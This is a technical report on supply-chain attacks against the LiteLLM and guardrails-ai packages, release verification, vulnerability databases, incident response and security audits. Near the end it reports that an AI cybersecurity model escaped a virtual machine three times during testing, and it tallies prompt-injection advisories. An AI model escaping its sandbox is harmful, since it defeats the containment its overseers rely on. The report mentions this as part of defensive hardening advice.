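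The infected package, LiteLLM 1.107.0, appeared on PyPI at 11:39 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM noticed shortly before 13:00, and the package was unavailable from 13:23. The Docker images stayed available an hour longer because the people with access to that registry were asleep. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the tags `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable` also pointed to infected images until 14:20, so a server could have received 1.107.0 even if its configuration never specified that version.

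Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could reach. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. As in March, the malware ran whenever Python started. Installing a clean version over the top was not enough, and the Korean summary told users to delete the malicious files first.

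### What the March reforms did in October

LiteLLM had rebuilt its release process after the March attack, in which a compromised security scanner stole its permanent PyPI credentials. Dholakia and Jaff said at the time that the new signatures were meant to protect users if somebody published with stolen registry credentials, tampered with a package in the registry, or moved a tag after release, but the October attacker did none of these things.

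| Control | Role in October |
|---|---|
| Isolated environments for tests and scans | Irrelevant, because no build tool was malicious |
| Build tools pinned to exact versions | Irrelevant, for the same reason |
| Docker release tags that nobody can change | Irrelevant, because the attacker published a new version |
| Trusted Publishing | Bypassed, because the official workflow did the publishing |
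| Image signing with cosign | Bypassed, because the pipeline signed the malware |
| Separate release repository | Bypassed with the owner's token, after blocking the first attempt |
| Approval from an account tied to an office device | Relaxed earlier that week |

These reforms were still worth making. In March, one stolen set of credentials was enough to publish malware. In October, the attacker needed the owner's token, collected two more identities and had to disable a repository's protections, which somebody could have noticed. Trusted Publishing would also have blocked the method used in March. The cosign signatures would not have helped in March, because they cover only Docker images and the malware was in the PyPI packages.

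LiteLLM's first incident report said the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls". The later analysis contradicts this. The controls were separate but not independent, because the owner's token could override several of them. Wang notes that the attacker could also have used the token to remove the relaxed approval rule altogether. Removing it would have left another suspicious entry in the logs, though, and Wang says the attacker used the separate identities to avoid leaving such entries.

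SLSA provenance, which LiteLLM was still planning in March, would probably not have raised an alarm by itself, because it would have listed the right releaser and build service. A signed record about the releaser's own source code, at source level 3, might have helped. Switching off the branch's protections interrupts the continuous enforcement that level requires, so a deployer's tool could have rejected the release. This would have worked only if the attacker couldn't alter those records with the owner's token, and few projects publish such records.

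Revoking the master key in May would have been the easiest remedy. A token limited to proposing code changes would also have confined the attacker to a much smaller part of the organisation.

### What LiteLLM changed afterwards

In response to the attack, LiteLLM locked its public registries and removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it was sure of. It then began revoking every token for its internal systems and suppliers, including those it had no reason to think the attacker had taken. On 30 October, the company published *What we are changing after October 21*, a post about why the March reforms had failed to prevent the attack, what it had changed and what it was committing to change.

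Deployers can see some of the changes, most clearly the new cosign key and the later move to keyless signing. On 2 November, LiteLLM also announced a different release schedule and a trial of a long-term support version. A slower schedule could remove the pressure that led the company to relax its approval rule, although releases remained very frequent for the rest of November.

Keyless signing would not have stopped the October attack, because the malicious build would have run from the same workflow in the same repository and received a valid certificate. A deployer who depends on LiteLLM should therefore ask the company whether one account can still switch off the releaser's restrictions and whether every release again needs approval from the office device.

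### Verifying one release

A deployer can check a release in the following order, preferably on a machine that holds no credentials.

1. **Choose a version that has been public for several days, unless it fixes an urgent vulnerability.** This would have stopped both attacks, because other people discovered each malicious version within about two hours.

2. **Find the version's tag and release notes in the source repository.** This would have stopped either attack if the attacker had not created a tag. An attacker with a powerful enough token can create one, so finding a tag doesn't settle the matter.

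3. **Download the file without installing it, and record its hash.** For a Python package, `pip download --no-deps --only-binary :all:` fetches the ready-built file without running its code. The hash would have stopped neither attack, but it ensures that the later checks apply to the file that the deployer eventually installs.

4. **Check the signature or attestation against an identity noted from an earlier release.** This might have stopped the May attack, if guardrails-ai normally published attestations and the attacker uploaded the package from outside the pipeline. It would not have stopped the October attack, in which the identity was correct.

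5. **Compare the unpacked files with the tagged source and with the previous release.** This would very probably have stopped both. LiteLLM 1.107.0 contained a `.pth` file, like version 1.82.8 in March, and a file named `sitecustomize.py`, which Python also runs at every start, according to Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*. An ordinary library rarely needs either, so a deployer can search for them in seconds. Other differences, such as package metadata, are usually harmless.

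6. **Rebuild the compiled parts from the project's usual source repository.** This could have exposed the October malware, part of which was compiled. A deployer who followed the altered releaser's instructions would have rebuilt the malware instead. The step would have added little in May, when a comparison of the Python files was enough.

7. **Run the release in an isolated environment with fake keys, and watch its network connections.** This would have protected the real keys in both attacks. It might not have revealed the malware, which can wait or check where it is running before it acts.

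8. **Deploy only the file that passed.** For a Python package, this means a lockfile with hashes. For a Docker image, it means the image's digest (its hash) instead of a tag such as `latest`. In October, this would have protected servers that were already running an earlier image and restarted during the attack. A lockfile would have done the same for existing guardrails-ai installations in May.

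Maintainers can do much of this checking for everybody. After the March attack, LiteLLM compared its earlier releases with the corresponding Git commits and published the hashes of 20 PyPI versions that matched. Such a list is most useful if it comes from an account that the release pipeline can't control. Otherwise, an attacker who can publish a package could also publish a hash that matches it.

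No deployer can repeat all eight steps for a project that releases several versions a day. A more realistic approach is to adopt one version every month or so and check it thoroughly. For an urgent security fix, the deployer can skip the waiting period and the rebuild but should still compare the files, because users rushing to update are easy targets for the next malicious release.

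## Monitoring for vulnerabilities and responding to them

A release can pass every check when a deployer installs it and later turn out to be flawed or malicious. The deployer normally learns this from an advisory, and how soon depends on which database their scanner uses. After an attacker published guardrails-ai 0.10.1 in May 2026, the fastest public database had an entry timestamped less than five hours later, while the slowest took nearly 25 days.

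### From a private report to an alert

LiteLLM handled its SQL injection flaw, CVE-2026-42208, in the usual way. After a researcher reported it privately, LiteLLM fixed the flaw in a stable release and only then published an advisory on GitHub, which covered versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. If LiteLLM had published the advisory first, attackers would have known about the flaw before any user could install the fix.

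GitHub supports this order of work by letting maintainers draft an advisory in private and write the fix in a temporary private copy of the repository. Once they publish the advisory, several databases add it at different speeds. GitHub's staff review some advisories by checking the report and matching it to package names and versions. A reviewed advisory can trigger Dependabot alerts. GitHub can also reserve a CVE identifier and later publish the record in the CVE list, which the nonprofit MITRE runs with money from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

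NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) copies new CVE records within about an hour, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026), and analysts may then add a severity score and a list of affected products. The Python Packaging Authority (PyPA), a volunteer group that maintains Python's packaging tools, has its own database. OSV gathers entries from GitHub, PyPA and others into one format.

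*Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) measured some of these delays using 288,604 advisories in GitHub's database. GitHub had reviewed only 8.2% of them, partly because many of the rest concern software outside the package indexes it covers. Among reviewed advisories published after June 2022, the median review came 2 days after the fixed version if the maintainers had published the advisory on GitHub, and 28 days after it if GitHub had imported the advisory from NVD. A quarter of the imported advisories took more than 127 days. This is a good reason to prefer tools whose maintainers publish advisories on GitHub, as LiteLLM and Guardrails AI do.

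Segal and colleagues also built a queueing model of the process. With their estimates, the average time in days from fix to review is roughly:

average wait = 1 ÷ (3.433 − 3.413) + 167 × p

Here 3.433 is the number of advisories GitHub can review in a day, 3.413 is the number that arrive, and p is the share that reach NVD first. The average wait is 129 days at the observed share of 47.4%, and would be 67 days at 10%. The averages are much longer than the medians because a few advisories wait for years. The first term deserves more attention than the paper gives it, because reviewing capacity exceeds arrivals by only 0.6%. Even a small rise in reports would make the modelled queue grow without limit. GitHub can add reviewers, but reports have risen by far more than 0.6% since the study.

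### The guardrails-ai records

The attacker uploaded guardrails-ai 0.10.1 at about 01:00 UTC on 12 May. A deployer watching only one source would have waited this long for news:

| Source | First entry (UTC) | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| OSV's malicious-package entries | 12 May, 05:49 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| The project's own advisory | 12 May, hour unknown | 30 hours at most |
| GitHub's reviewed advisories | 19 May, 15:40 | 7 days 15 hours |
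| The CVE list | 5 June, 19:35 | 24 days 19 hours |
| NVD and PyPA | 5 June, 20:17 | 24 days 19 hours |

The 05:49 time makes OSV look slightly faster than it was. According to the import data in OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026), the shared list of malicious packages received the report at 06:23, so scanners probably couldn't access it until then. Gurucul gives the date of the project's own advisory, but not the hour.

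None of these entries would have kept the malware off a machine. Researchers identified the package within about two hours, and PyPI had probably quarantined it before the first entry appeared. The entries were useful for finding machines that had already installed it. Until a deployer found those machines, the attacker could keep using any keys the malware had copied. A deployer who relied on NVD alone would have left those keys working for more than three weeks.

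GitHub took about a week after publication to review this advisory, which was unusually slow. Segal and colleagues found that it reviewed 95.4% of maintainers' own advisories within five days of publication. GitHub reserved the identifier CVE-2026-45758 on 13 May and included it in the reviewed advisory on 19 May, but took another 17 days to publish the CVE record. The CVE Program calls an identifier that is public before its record is published "Reserved But Public" and has a web form for reporting one.

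PyPA's entry was late and wrong. As it stood on 9 June, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-206* (2026) gave the affected range as every version up to 0.10.1. Its separate list of affected versions left out 0.10.1 and contained more than 100 earlier releases that were not part of the attack. A scanner that followed the range would have flagged 0.10.0, the version the maintainers had told users to return to, while one that used only the list would have missed the malicious release, 0.10.1.

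A deployer should therefore watch at least OSV's malicious-package entries and the project's own advisories, and use the slower databases for corrections. The June CVE record, for example, could include advice to upgrade to 0.10.2, which didn't exist when GitHub reviewed the advisory in May. Scanning weekly would lose most of OSV's speed advantage, because it adds an average of three and a half days to the database's own delay. Matching a stored SBOM against new entries takes little computing time, so a deployer can do it every hour.

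### NVD and the CVE programme in 2026

NVD was the obvious database to watch until 15 April 2026, when NIST stopped aiming to analyse every CVE. NIST (2026) attributed the change to growth in submissions, which rose 263% between 2020 and 2025 and were nearly a third higher in early 2026 than a year before. Its staff analysed almost 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but there were 48,171 new CVEs that year (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

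NIST now prioritises three groups of vulnerabilities for analysis. Security Magazine lists these as vulnerabilities listed in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, those in software that the federal government uses, and those in software that a US executive order defines as critical. NIST aims to analyse the first group within one business day, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Other CVEs still appear in NVD, but NIST analyses them only if somebody requests it and NIST has time. NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score to records submitted with one.

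The guardrails-ai record apparently didn't qualify for priority. NVD still showed no analysis by NIST in August, two months after receiving the record. This did little harm because GitHub had supplied a score, but a tool that accepts only NIST's scores would have had no score for this vulnerability.

Scanners can also miss vulnerabilities because product names don't match. BaseFortify's *Make Sense of It All* (2026) points out that software inventories rarely use the naming formats of NVD or the CVE list. The CVE record for the malicious release gives the product as "guardrails", while a lockfile contains the package name `guardrails-ai`, so a scanner that looks for an exact match won't connect them. In *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026), Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on software identifiers, says that a large and growing share of new CVE records have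 no machine-readable identifier, and calls this the programme's most important problem. OSV's entries for Python use PyPI's names, which is another reason to start with OSV.

The CVE programme's funding is safer than it was in 2025, when its contract nearly ran out. CISA and MITRE have renegotiated the contract, and *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (Brumfield, 2026) reports from unnamed sources that the money now seems to be a protected item in CISA's budget. But the programme's workload is growing. It had published more than 67,000 CVEs by mid-September, and *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) cites a forecast of 96,000 for the year, about twice the 2025 total. CISA published a plan in September to improve the quality of records, but Brian Fox of Sonatype told Starks that he would believe in it when he could see better data.

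### Ordinary flaws in guardrail tools

Most advisories for guardrail tools concern programming mistakes of well-known kinds:

| Flaw | Kind and effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails AI, CVE-2024-45858 | Code injection: a malicious XML file could run code on the machine of whoever loaded it | 0.5.10 |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42208 | SQL injection: an attacker without an account could send commands to the gateway's database | 1.83.7 |
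| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-35030 | Authentication bypass: an attacker could get past the login if the deployer had turned on JWT authentication | 1.83.0 |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-30623 | Command injection through a third-party library: a user with a valid key could run commands on the server | 1.83.7 |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-48710 | Authentication bypass: an outsider could reach management pages under three specific conditions | 1.84.0 |

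Dependency scanners can miss flaws in old installations. The Guardrails AI flaw has a CVE number from 2024, but the PyPA entry that OSV reproduces did not appear until 7 July 2026. A scanner that relied on that entry would have passed a vulnerable version for well over a year.

Upgrading doesn't always fully fix a vulnerability. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported that its guardrail logs could contain API keys in plain text, and said the problem's duration was "unknown". A fixed version stops new keys from entering the logs, but the old entries remain in spending records, monitoring systems and backups. Deployers who used the affected type of custom guardrail also had to replace the keys and clean the logs.

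Deployers may learn of other faults only from release notes. The release notes for NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, for example, list fixes that stopped the software from passing text when a check had failed to run. Deployers should therefore read release notes as well as advisories, and look in them for changes to how the guardrail behaves.

### What the weakness categories miss

In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) examined whether advisories describe the risks of software built on language models. They searched GitHub's advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain", and found 295 advisories affecting 133 packages. They judged that 84 of the packages, including LiteLLM, existed mainly to run or coordinate language models, and that 16 others often supported such systems. They then randomly sampled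 100 of the 260 advisories for these 100 packages.

Advisories classify flaws with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list of programming errors. Code injection was the most frequent category among the 295, with 24 cases, followed by command injection and unsafe loading of stored data with 22 each. Shifat and colleagues found no new kind of programming error specific to language models.

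Two of them then independently labelled the sample with a different list, the ten main risks for language model applications published by the security organisation OWASP. Their agreement was good (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.76). An advisory could have several labels, and 37 did:

| OWASP risk | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
| Excessive agency (the model can do too much) | 20 |
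| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption of resources | 17 |
| Improper handling of the model's output | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
| Weaknesses in vectors and embeddings | 1 |

The CWE labels don't show how an attacker reaches a flaw. In seven advisories, prompt injection, careless handling of output and excessive agency occurred together. An attacker's text influenced the model, the application trusted the model's output, and a tool acted on it. The CWE label for such a case might be "command injection", the same as for a flaw that an attacker reaches through an ordinary web form. GitHub's advisory format has no field for whether a language model is involved. A guardrail could block the route through the model until a fix arrives, but not the route through the web form, so a guardrail deployer has to read the advisory's text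 to find out which route applies.

Shifat and colleagues applied the supply chain label to many accidental flaws in packages that other systems depend on, so the figure doesn't mean that attackers tampered with 44 releases. The keyword search may also have missed relevant advisories, and it could not find undisclosed flaws. The sample contained no advisories about misinformation, probably because people seldom file a security advisory when a model is wrong. A guard model with poor recall is unlikely to appear in these databases for much the same reason.

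### Setting deadlines

Deployers can't fix everything at once, so they rank advisories by severity and by the likelihood of an attack. The usual severity score, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), runs from 0 to 10 and combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much damage the attacker could do. OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026) scores the malicious guardrails-ai release at 9.6, which counts as critical. Under version 3.1 of the formula, its exploitability is about 2.8 and its impact is 6.0. The formula adds these, multiplies the sum by 1.08 because the damage can spread beyond the package, and rounds up to 9.6.

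A high severity score doesn't mean that anyone is exploiting the vulnerability. To check for actual or likely attacks, a deployer can use two other sources. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives a daily estimate of the probability that attackers will exploit a given CVE within 30 days. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists CVEs with evidence of real attacks. A CVE's absence from the catalogue is weak evidence of safety, because someone has to notice and report an attack before CISA can list the CVE.

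The deployer's own setup can matter more than any of these scores. LiteLLM rated CVE-2026-35030 critical, but the flaw affects only gateways with JWT authentication, which is off by default. A reasonable scheme might look like this:

| Situation | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Attacks are known and an attacker could reach the flaw | 24 hours |
| High or critical score, reachable without an account, no known attacks | 3 days |
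| The attacker needs a valid key or an unusual setting that the deployer uses | 2 weeks |
| The deployer's setup doesn't expose the flaw | Next routine upgrade, with the reason on file |

When the advisory for CVE-2026-42208 appeared, this scheme would have given a team with a public LiteLLM gateway three days to fix it. Attackers were exploiting it within 36 hours, so that would have been too slow. Somebody must therefore keep checking unfixed vulnerabilities and shorten the deadline when new information shows a higher risk. For a gateway that holds the keys to every model provider, I would treat the second row like the first.

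Malicious releases don't belong in this table. EPSS and KEV both work from CVE identifiers, and the guardrails-ai release had no public CVE record until 5 June. Three days later, CISA's assessment in that record listed its exploitation status as "none", although the release was itself an attack. The category probably refers to people exploiting a flaw, and the malware didn't depend on one. A deployer who sorted alerts by exploitation status would have put this urgent alert near the bottom.

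### The gap between patch and upgrade

Publishing a fix also tells attackers where the flaw was. They can compare the new version with the old one and work out how to attack anyone who hasn't upgraded. The period of danger depends on three times, all in days:

exposure = delay before the alert + time to upgrade − time attackers need

Suppose a deployer takes a week to upgrade after an alert. Segal and colleagues found a median delay of 2 days for maintainers' own advisories, so the fix would be in place on day 9. If attackers need two weeks to build a working attack, the deployer upgrades five days before it is ready. If they need one day, the deployer is exposed for eight days. For advisories imported from NVD, the median delay is 28 days, so the deployer would be exposed for 21 days if attackers need two weeks and 34 days if they need one day.

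AI shortens the last of the three times. LiteLLM warned that, with AI agents, a public patch can give attackers "an immediate blueprint", and it has begun to release fixes for the most severe vulnerabilities privately first. LiteLLM gave no measurements and has a private registry to promote, but its reasoning is sound. AI agents are now good at comparing two versions of a program and testing ideas about what changed, and much of the old safety margin came from how long this work took people.

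Deployers can't always respond by upgrading faster. In *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026), six computing experts explain that an application built from many open-source components has to wait for each component to be patched and released in turn. In May, for example, Guardrails AI's limit on LiteLLM versions excluded the fix for CVE-2026-42208. A deployer in that position can switch off the affected feature, restrict network access to the gateway, or override the limit and test the result.

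AI is also increasing the number of reports that maintainers must handle. Tools can find flaws and write patches quickly, but a person still has to judge whether each report is real and each patch is safe. Few projects have many people who can do this, and Segal and colleagues found that at least half of the credited reviewers on maintainers' own advisories had never reviewed one before. Money is scarce too. Zorz notes that the Apache Software Foundation, whose projects run largely on volunteers, had an income of about $2.4 million in 2024. LiteLLM limits the load by paying bounties only for supply chain flaws and for access to the gateway without an account. That seems a sensible use of a small team, although it gives researchers less reason to report less serious flaws.

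More vulnerability reports can improve security, because researchers are finding flaws that attackers might otherwise have found first. The reports only help if maintainers read and act on them, which a deployer can check by looking at how long the project took to fix its last few vulnerabilities.

### After a malicious release

Installing the fixed version normally remedies a vulnerability, but it isn't enough after a malicious release, because the harm begins when the malware runs. According to OSV, the guardrails-ai malware stole credentials, tried to spread to every package it could publish to, and tried to stay on the machine. Uninstalling the package doesn't revoke stolen credentials, and it may not remove whatever the malware left behind.

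A deployer who finds such a release should work in roughly this order:

1. Disconnect the affected machines, but keep their disks and logs. Search lockfiles, build logs and container images for other copies, including on developers' laptops and build servers.

2. Decide what happens to the traffic. An application without its guardrail must either stop or run unprotected, unless there is a second guardrail to take over. It is much better to make this choice before an incident.

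3. List every credential that the affected machines could read, and revoke them all from a clean machine. New keys created on an infected machine may go straight to the attacker. For an AI gateway, the list includes the master key, the virtual keys, the database password and the keys of every model provider and guardrail vendor.

4. Look for signs that somebody used the stolen credentials. The guardrails-ai advisory told users to check their GitHub accounts for workflows and repositories they didn't recognise. Cloud logs, bills from model providers and any packages that the organisation publishes need the same check. OSV's entry also lists four internet domains to search for in network logs.

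5. Rebuild the machines from a clean image, with a version that the maintainers have confirmed is safe. Restore the guardrail's rules and model weights from a trusted copy, because the malware could have changed them.

6. Tell customers and authorities where the law or a contract requires it.

Revoking credentials is the step that people most often leave unfinished. Guardrails AI did it for users of its own services by cancelling every API key for Snowglobe and the Guardrails Hub at a fixed time, about 44 hours after the upload, but it couldn't cancel users' cloud or GitHub keys. The October attack on LiteLLM began with a key that staff had listed for revocation in May but never revoked.

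## Independent security audits

Advisories cover known flaws. To look for others, a maintainer can commission an outside security audit. LiteLLM brought in three outside security firms in 2026. Their work led to fixes, but the unrevoked key behind the October compromise was apparently outside the scope of all three.

### How an audit works

The company behind an open-source AI gateway usually pays for its security audit, which gives the auditors a reason to please the company. This conflict is manageable if the fee doesn't depend on the result, the auditors have no stake in the product, and the contract lets them publish their findings. A sponsor such as a foundation can pay instead, although some sponsors have products of their own to promote.

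The client and the auditors then agree on the scope, which should name the repositories, the features and the exact commit, and list what the auditors will leave out. For a gateway, the code that handles live requests is an obvious choice to include. Validators, the administration dashboard and the release workflows take extra time, so a client on a tight budget may exclude them.

Before reading much code, the auditors write a threat model, a short account of what needs protecting, who might attack it and what access they already have. A gateway's threat model might include an outsider on the internet, an employee with a valid virtual key, and a thief with a developer's GitHub account. These assumptions determine what counts as a flaw. For example, if a gateway intentionally lets administrators upload and run their own guardrail code on the server, the ability to run code there is a serious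 vulnerability only if ordinary users can gain it too.

The auditors then trace how untrusted input moves through the program, read the login and permission checks by hand, and attack a running copy. They also use automated tools, including fuzzers, which feed a program large amounts of malformed input to make it fail. A working attack is the best evidence for a finding, because the maintainer can repeat it.

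The auditors rate the severity of each finding. The maintainer fixes the flaws, and the auditors test the fixes. This retest is usually short and doesn't cover other changes made in the meantime. The maintainer or the auditors then publish the report, preferably after users have had time to upgrade.

### Reading an audit report

A deployer should first compare the audited commit with the version it runs, then check what the audit excluded, how many days the auditors spent, and the status of each finding after the retest. A report with no findings after two days' work on a large gateway gives much less assurance than one with a dozen fixed findings after six weeks.

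An audit report has no fixed expiry date. It loses value quickly if the maintainer rewrites the login system or changes how the software stores keys, and more slowly if most changes are to the documentation. It can also become outdated when the code hasn't changed, because auditors' tools improve. One maintainer quoted in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* had commissioned an audit the year before, yet a new review found nine more vulnerabilities in four days. Trail of Bits, a security firm, did the new review itself and chose which comments to publish, but the case is plausible given how much AI tools improved that year.

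A deployer can check whether a guardrail project has been audited by looking at the project's security page and repository, and by searching the reports published by audit firms and the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a nonprofit that arranges audits of open-source software. An audit may exist even if this search finds nothing, because many clients keep their reports private, so the deployer should also ask the maintainer. An automated scan, like the one AI PatchLab published for Guardrails AI, is useful but much narrower than an audit.

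### The reviews after LiteLLM's March attack

LiteLLM has published summaries of its outside reviews in blog posts. Days after the March attack, Dholakia and Jaff said the company was working with Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, to confirm the source of the attack and verify the codebase. This was mainly forensic work, which reconstructs what an attacker did. Looking for other flaws is a separate task, though an investigator may notice some.

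Veria Labs did a broader review, covering the security of the gateway (which LiteLLM also calls the proxy), LiteLLM's planned improvements to its release pipeline, and the company's finding that the last 20 releases showed no signs of compromise.

Veria found a critical flaw in LiteLLM, CVE-2026-35030, that affected gateways where users log in with a JWT, a signed token that identifies the user. To save time, LiteLLM stored the result of each identity check and looked it up again by the first 20 characters of the token. Tokens that use the same signing algorithm begin with the same characters, so an attacker could forge a token whose beginning matched another user's, and LiteLLM would retrieve that user's stored identity. Version 1.83.0 fixed the flaw by using a hash of the whole token for the lookup. Storing results is normal practice, so an automated scan could easily have missed the mistake.

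Other people found the remaining flaws that LiteLLM announced with that release. The guardrail company Lakera discovered that any logged-in user could change the gateway's configuration, which could allow them to take over the administrator's account. A GitHub user had reported weak protection of stored passwords, and two researchers at iO Digital worked out how to exploit it. Several parts of the gateway gave users' password hashes to any logged-in user, and the login page accepted a hash in place of the password.

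LiteLLM's announcement doesn't include an audit report, the commit Veria examined or a list of the parts it checked. A deployer can confirm that LiteLLM fixed these flaws, but can't tell which parts of the gateway Veria examined and found sound.

LiteLLM's executives, Dholakia and Jaff, also drew too strong a conclusion from the early work when they wrote that, based on their investigation so far, "no unauthenticated attacks can be made against LiteLLM Proxy". The code already contained CVE-2026-42208, an SQL injection flaw that an attacker could exploit without an account. The flaw was still present in version 1.83.0, and LiteLLM learned of it through its new bug bounty programme. Veria was still auditing the gateway in April, so its finished audit might have found the flaw. But no audit can establish that a large program has no exploitable flaws.

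### Trail of Bits at LiteLLM

In partnership with OpenAI, Trail of Bits runs Patch the Planet, a programme for hardening open-source software. An engineer from the firm spends a week on each selected project, using AI models to search for bugs. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), security engineers review the findings before maintainers see them. The firm also writes patches.

The programme started in June 2026. Its first 19 projects included PyPI and Sigstore, which guardrail maintainers use to publish and sign their releases. In one of the first reviews, an OpenAI model took less than a day to build a set of fuzzing tests that Trail of Bits estimated would have taken an expert two to three weeks (*Introducing Patch the Planet*, 2026).

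LiteLLM was among the later projects. In a post after the October compromise, it announced that its engagement with Trail of Bits had ended and that it would release the fixes over the following three to four weeks. Trail of Bits had worked on its own findings and on reports from independent researchers.

Most of the fixes were to appear in public releases with advisories. Fixes for the most severe vulnerabilities were to go first to a private registry, a restricted download service that *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* (Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) announced. Users without access continue to run vulnerable software until the public release, and the vulnerabilities may become known before then, since anyone with access can compare the fixed version with the old one. A deployer that uses the public package should ask LiteLLM how long fixes stay private.

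### Whether the reviews covered the unrevoked key

| Reviewer | Timing | Scope as LiteLLM described it | Could it have found the key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | From March | The source of the March attack and the security of the codebase | No, if the work ended before 27 May |
| Veria Labs | From March, and continuing in April | The gateway, changes to the release pipeline, and the last 20 releases | Not in the spring, and unlikely later |
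| Trail of Bits | Ended after the October compromise or shortly before it | Vulnerabilities in LiteLLM's codebase | Unlikely |

The key did not become public until 27 May, so the reviews in March and April could not have found it. It was in a repository that Wang links to, `lite-harness`, which belongs to a separate GitHub organisation, LiteLLM-Labs. The key gave access to the experimental Agent Platform, whereas LiteLLM described Veria's continuing work as an audit of the gateway.

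LiteLLM's staff already knew about the exposed key, so more code review would probably not have helped. They needed somebody to check that they had revoked it, which an audit of the company's infrastructure could have done. The auditors would have searched every public repository for secrets, including overwritten commits, and tried each key they found. They could also have listed the credentials held by internal tools, which would have revealed that an experimental tool had the GitHub owner's token.

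Veria might have foreseen one part of the October attack when it reviewed the release pipeline in the spring. If it had considered an attacker who had stolen the owner's account, it could have warned that this account was able to switch off the pipeline's protections. LiteLLM's description of the review doesn't mention this scenario. Maintainers who commission an audit of a release pipeline should explicitly ask the auditor to consider it.

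### Audits with AI

AI models found less than 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the beginning of 2025 and more than 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Outsiders can therefore use these models to audit a guardrail without the maintainer's help.

*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Wiz used Anthropic's Claude Code to look for places where the LiteLLM gateway executes user input. They found that an attacker could open a session with an arbitrary token through the gateway's interface for connecting models to tools, and that a logged-in attacker could run code with full control of the server through LiteLLM's custom code guardrails. They also scanned about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the internet and found that nearly one in ten accepted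 a default master key or required no login. An audit of LiteLLM's source code can't find these gateways, because the weakness is in how each deployer configured them.

Anthropic launched its free OSS Scanner for maintainers on 8 October 2026. The service accepts established projects that are important to infrastructure and users' security. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* lists exposure to remote attacks and the number of users among the criteria, and says that new projects and forks usually don't qualify. LiteLLM would probably qualify because it processes untrusted text and has very many users, but a small validator maintained by one person probably would not.

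Core maintainers apply for Anthropic's security scans through GitHub. Once accepted, they receive an initial set of reports by email, each with an explanation of the suspected flaw, steps to reproduce it and sometimes a proposed fix. They can specify which inputs the scanner should treat as hostile and how it should rate severity. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* that nobody at Anthropic reviews these reports first, so the maintainers have to verify them. In return, unverified findings carry no automatic 90-day disclosure deadline, though one may start if Anthropic later validates a finding through its normal disclosure process.

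Two sets of figures give some idea of the accuracy:

| Findings that people checked | Result |
|---|---|
| 97 high and critical findings from an early version of OSS Scanner, in 48 projects | 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and 1 was invalid |
| 6,376 findings by Claude models that outside security firms reviewed, up to 2 November 2026 | 6,009 (94.2%) were valid |

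The first set comes from Pogorelec and the second from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026). An engineer at OpenSSL, a widely used encryption project, told Anthropic that early AI reports had been "appalling" but that Anthropic's recent reports were as good as people's, and sometimes better.

The 94.2% is still a generous measure, because it includes bugs that had already been reported and bugs that the maintainers won't fix, for example because an attacker can't normally reach the code. The firms also prioritized findings that looked severe, so the rate may differ for the 31,590 candidates they had not reviewed. Maintainers can expect most reports to be real, but neither set of figures measures how many vulnerabilities the models missed, so a scan with no findings doesn't prove that the code is safe.

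Other programmes filter findings before maintainers see them, which saves maintainers a lot of work but means someone else has to do it. In a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft, the organisers reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects, according to *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026).

Maintainers and deployers can also run their own audits with AI. A guide that OpenSSF (2026) announced in October recommends starting with a short prompt and a hint about where to look. It advises finding and validating flaws in separate steps, because an agent that does both at once often dismisses real ones. Since AI output varies, the user should repeat the search with several approaches until it yields nothing useful. People should review every AI-written patch, because models often fix a symptom and leave the cause.

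A written threat model makes these audits more accurate. Trail of Bits found that AI models rate everything as critical without guidance, and that good security documentation greatly reduced false positives for one cryptography project. A guardrail maintainer could help future auditors by stating in the repository what an ordinary user, an administrator and a custom guardrail are each allowed to do.

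The auditing agent is itself a risk. OpenSSF recommends running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can do. But Trail of Bits reports that one of OpenAI's cybersecurity models escaped from a virtual machine three times when the firm asked it to. The machine used for an AI audit should therefore hold no important credentials.

### Auditing code that changes every day

Critics object that an audit covers only the version examined. LiteLLM's releases are so frequent that the audited version could be dozens of releases old by the time an audit firm finished a month's work and the maintainer published the report.

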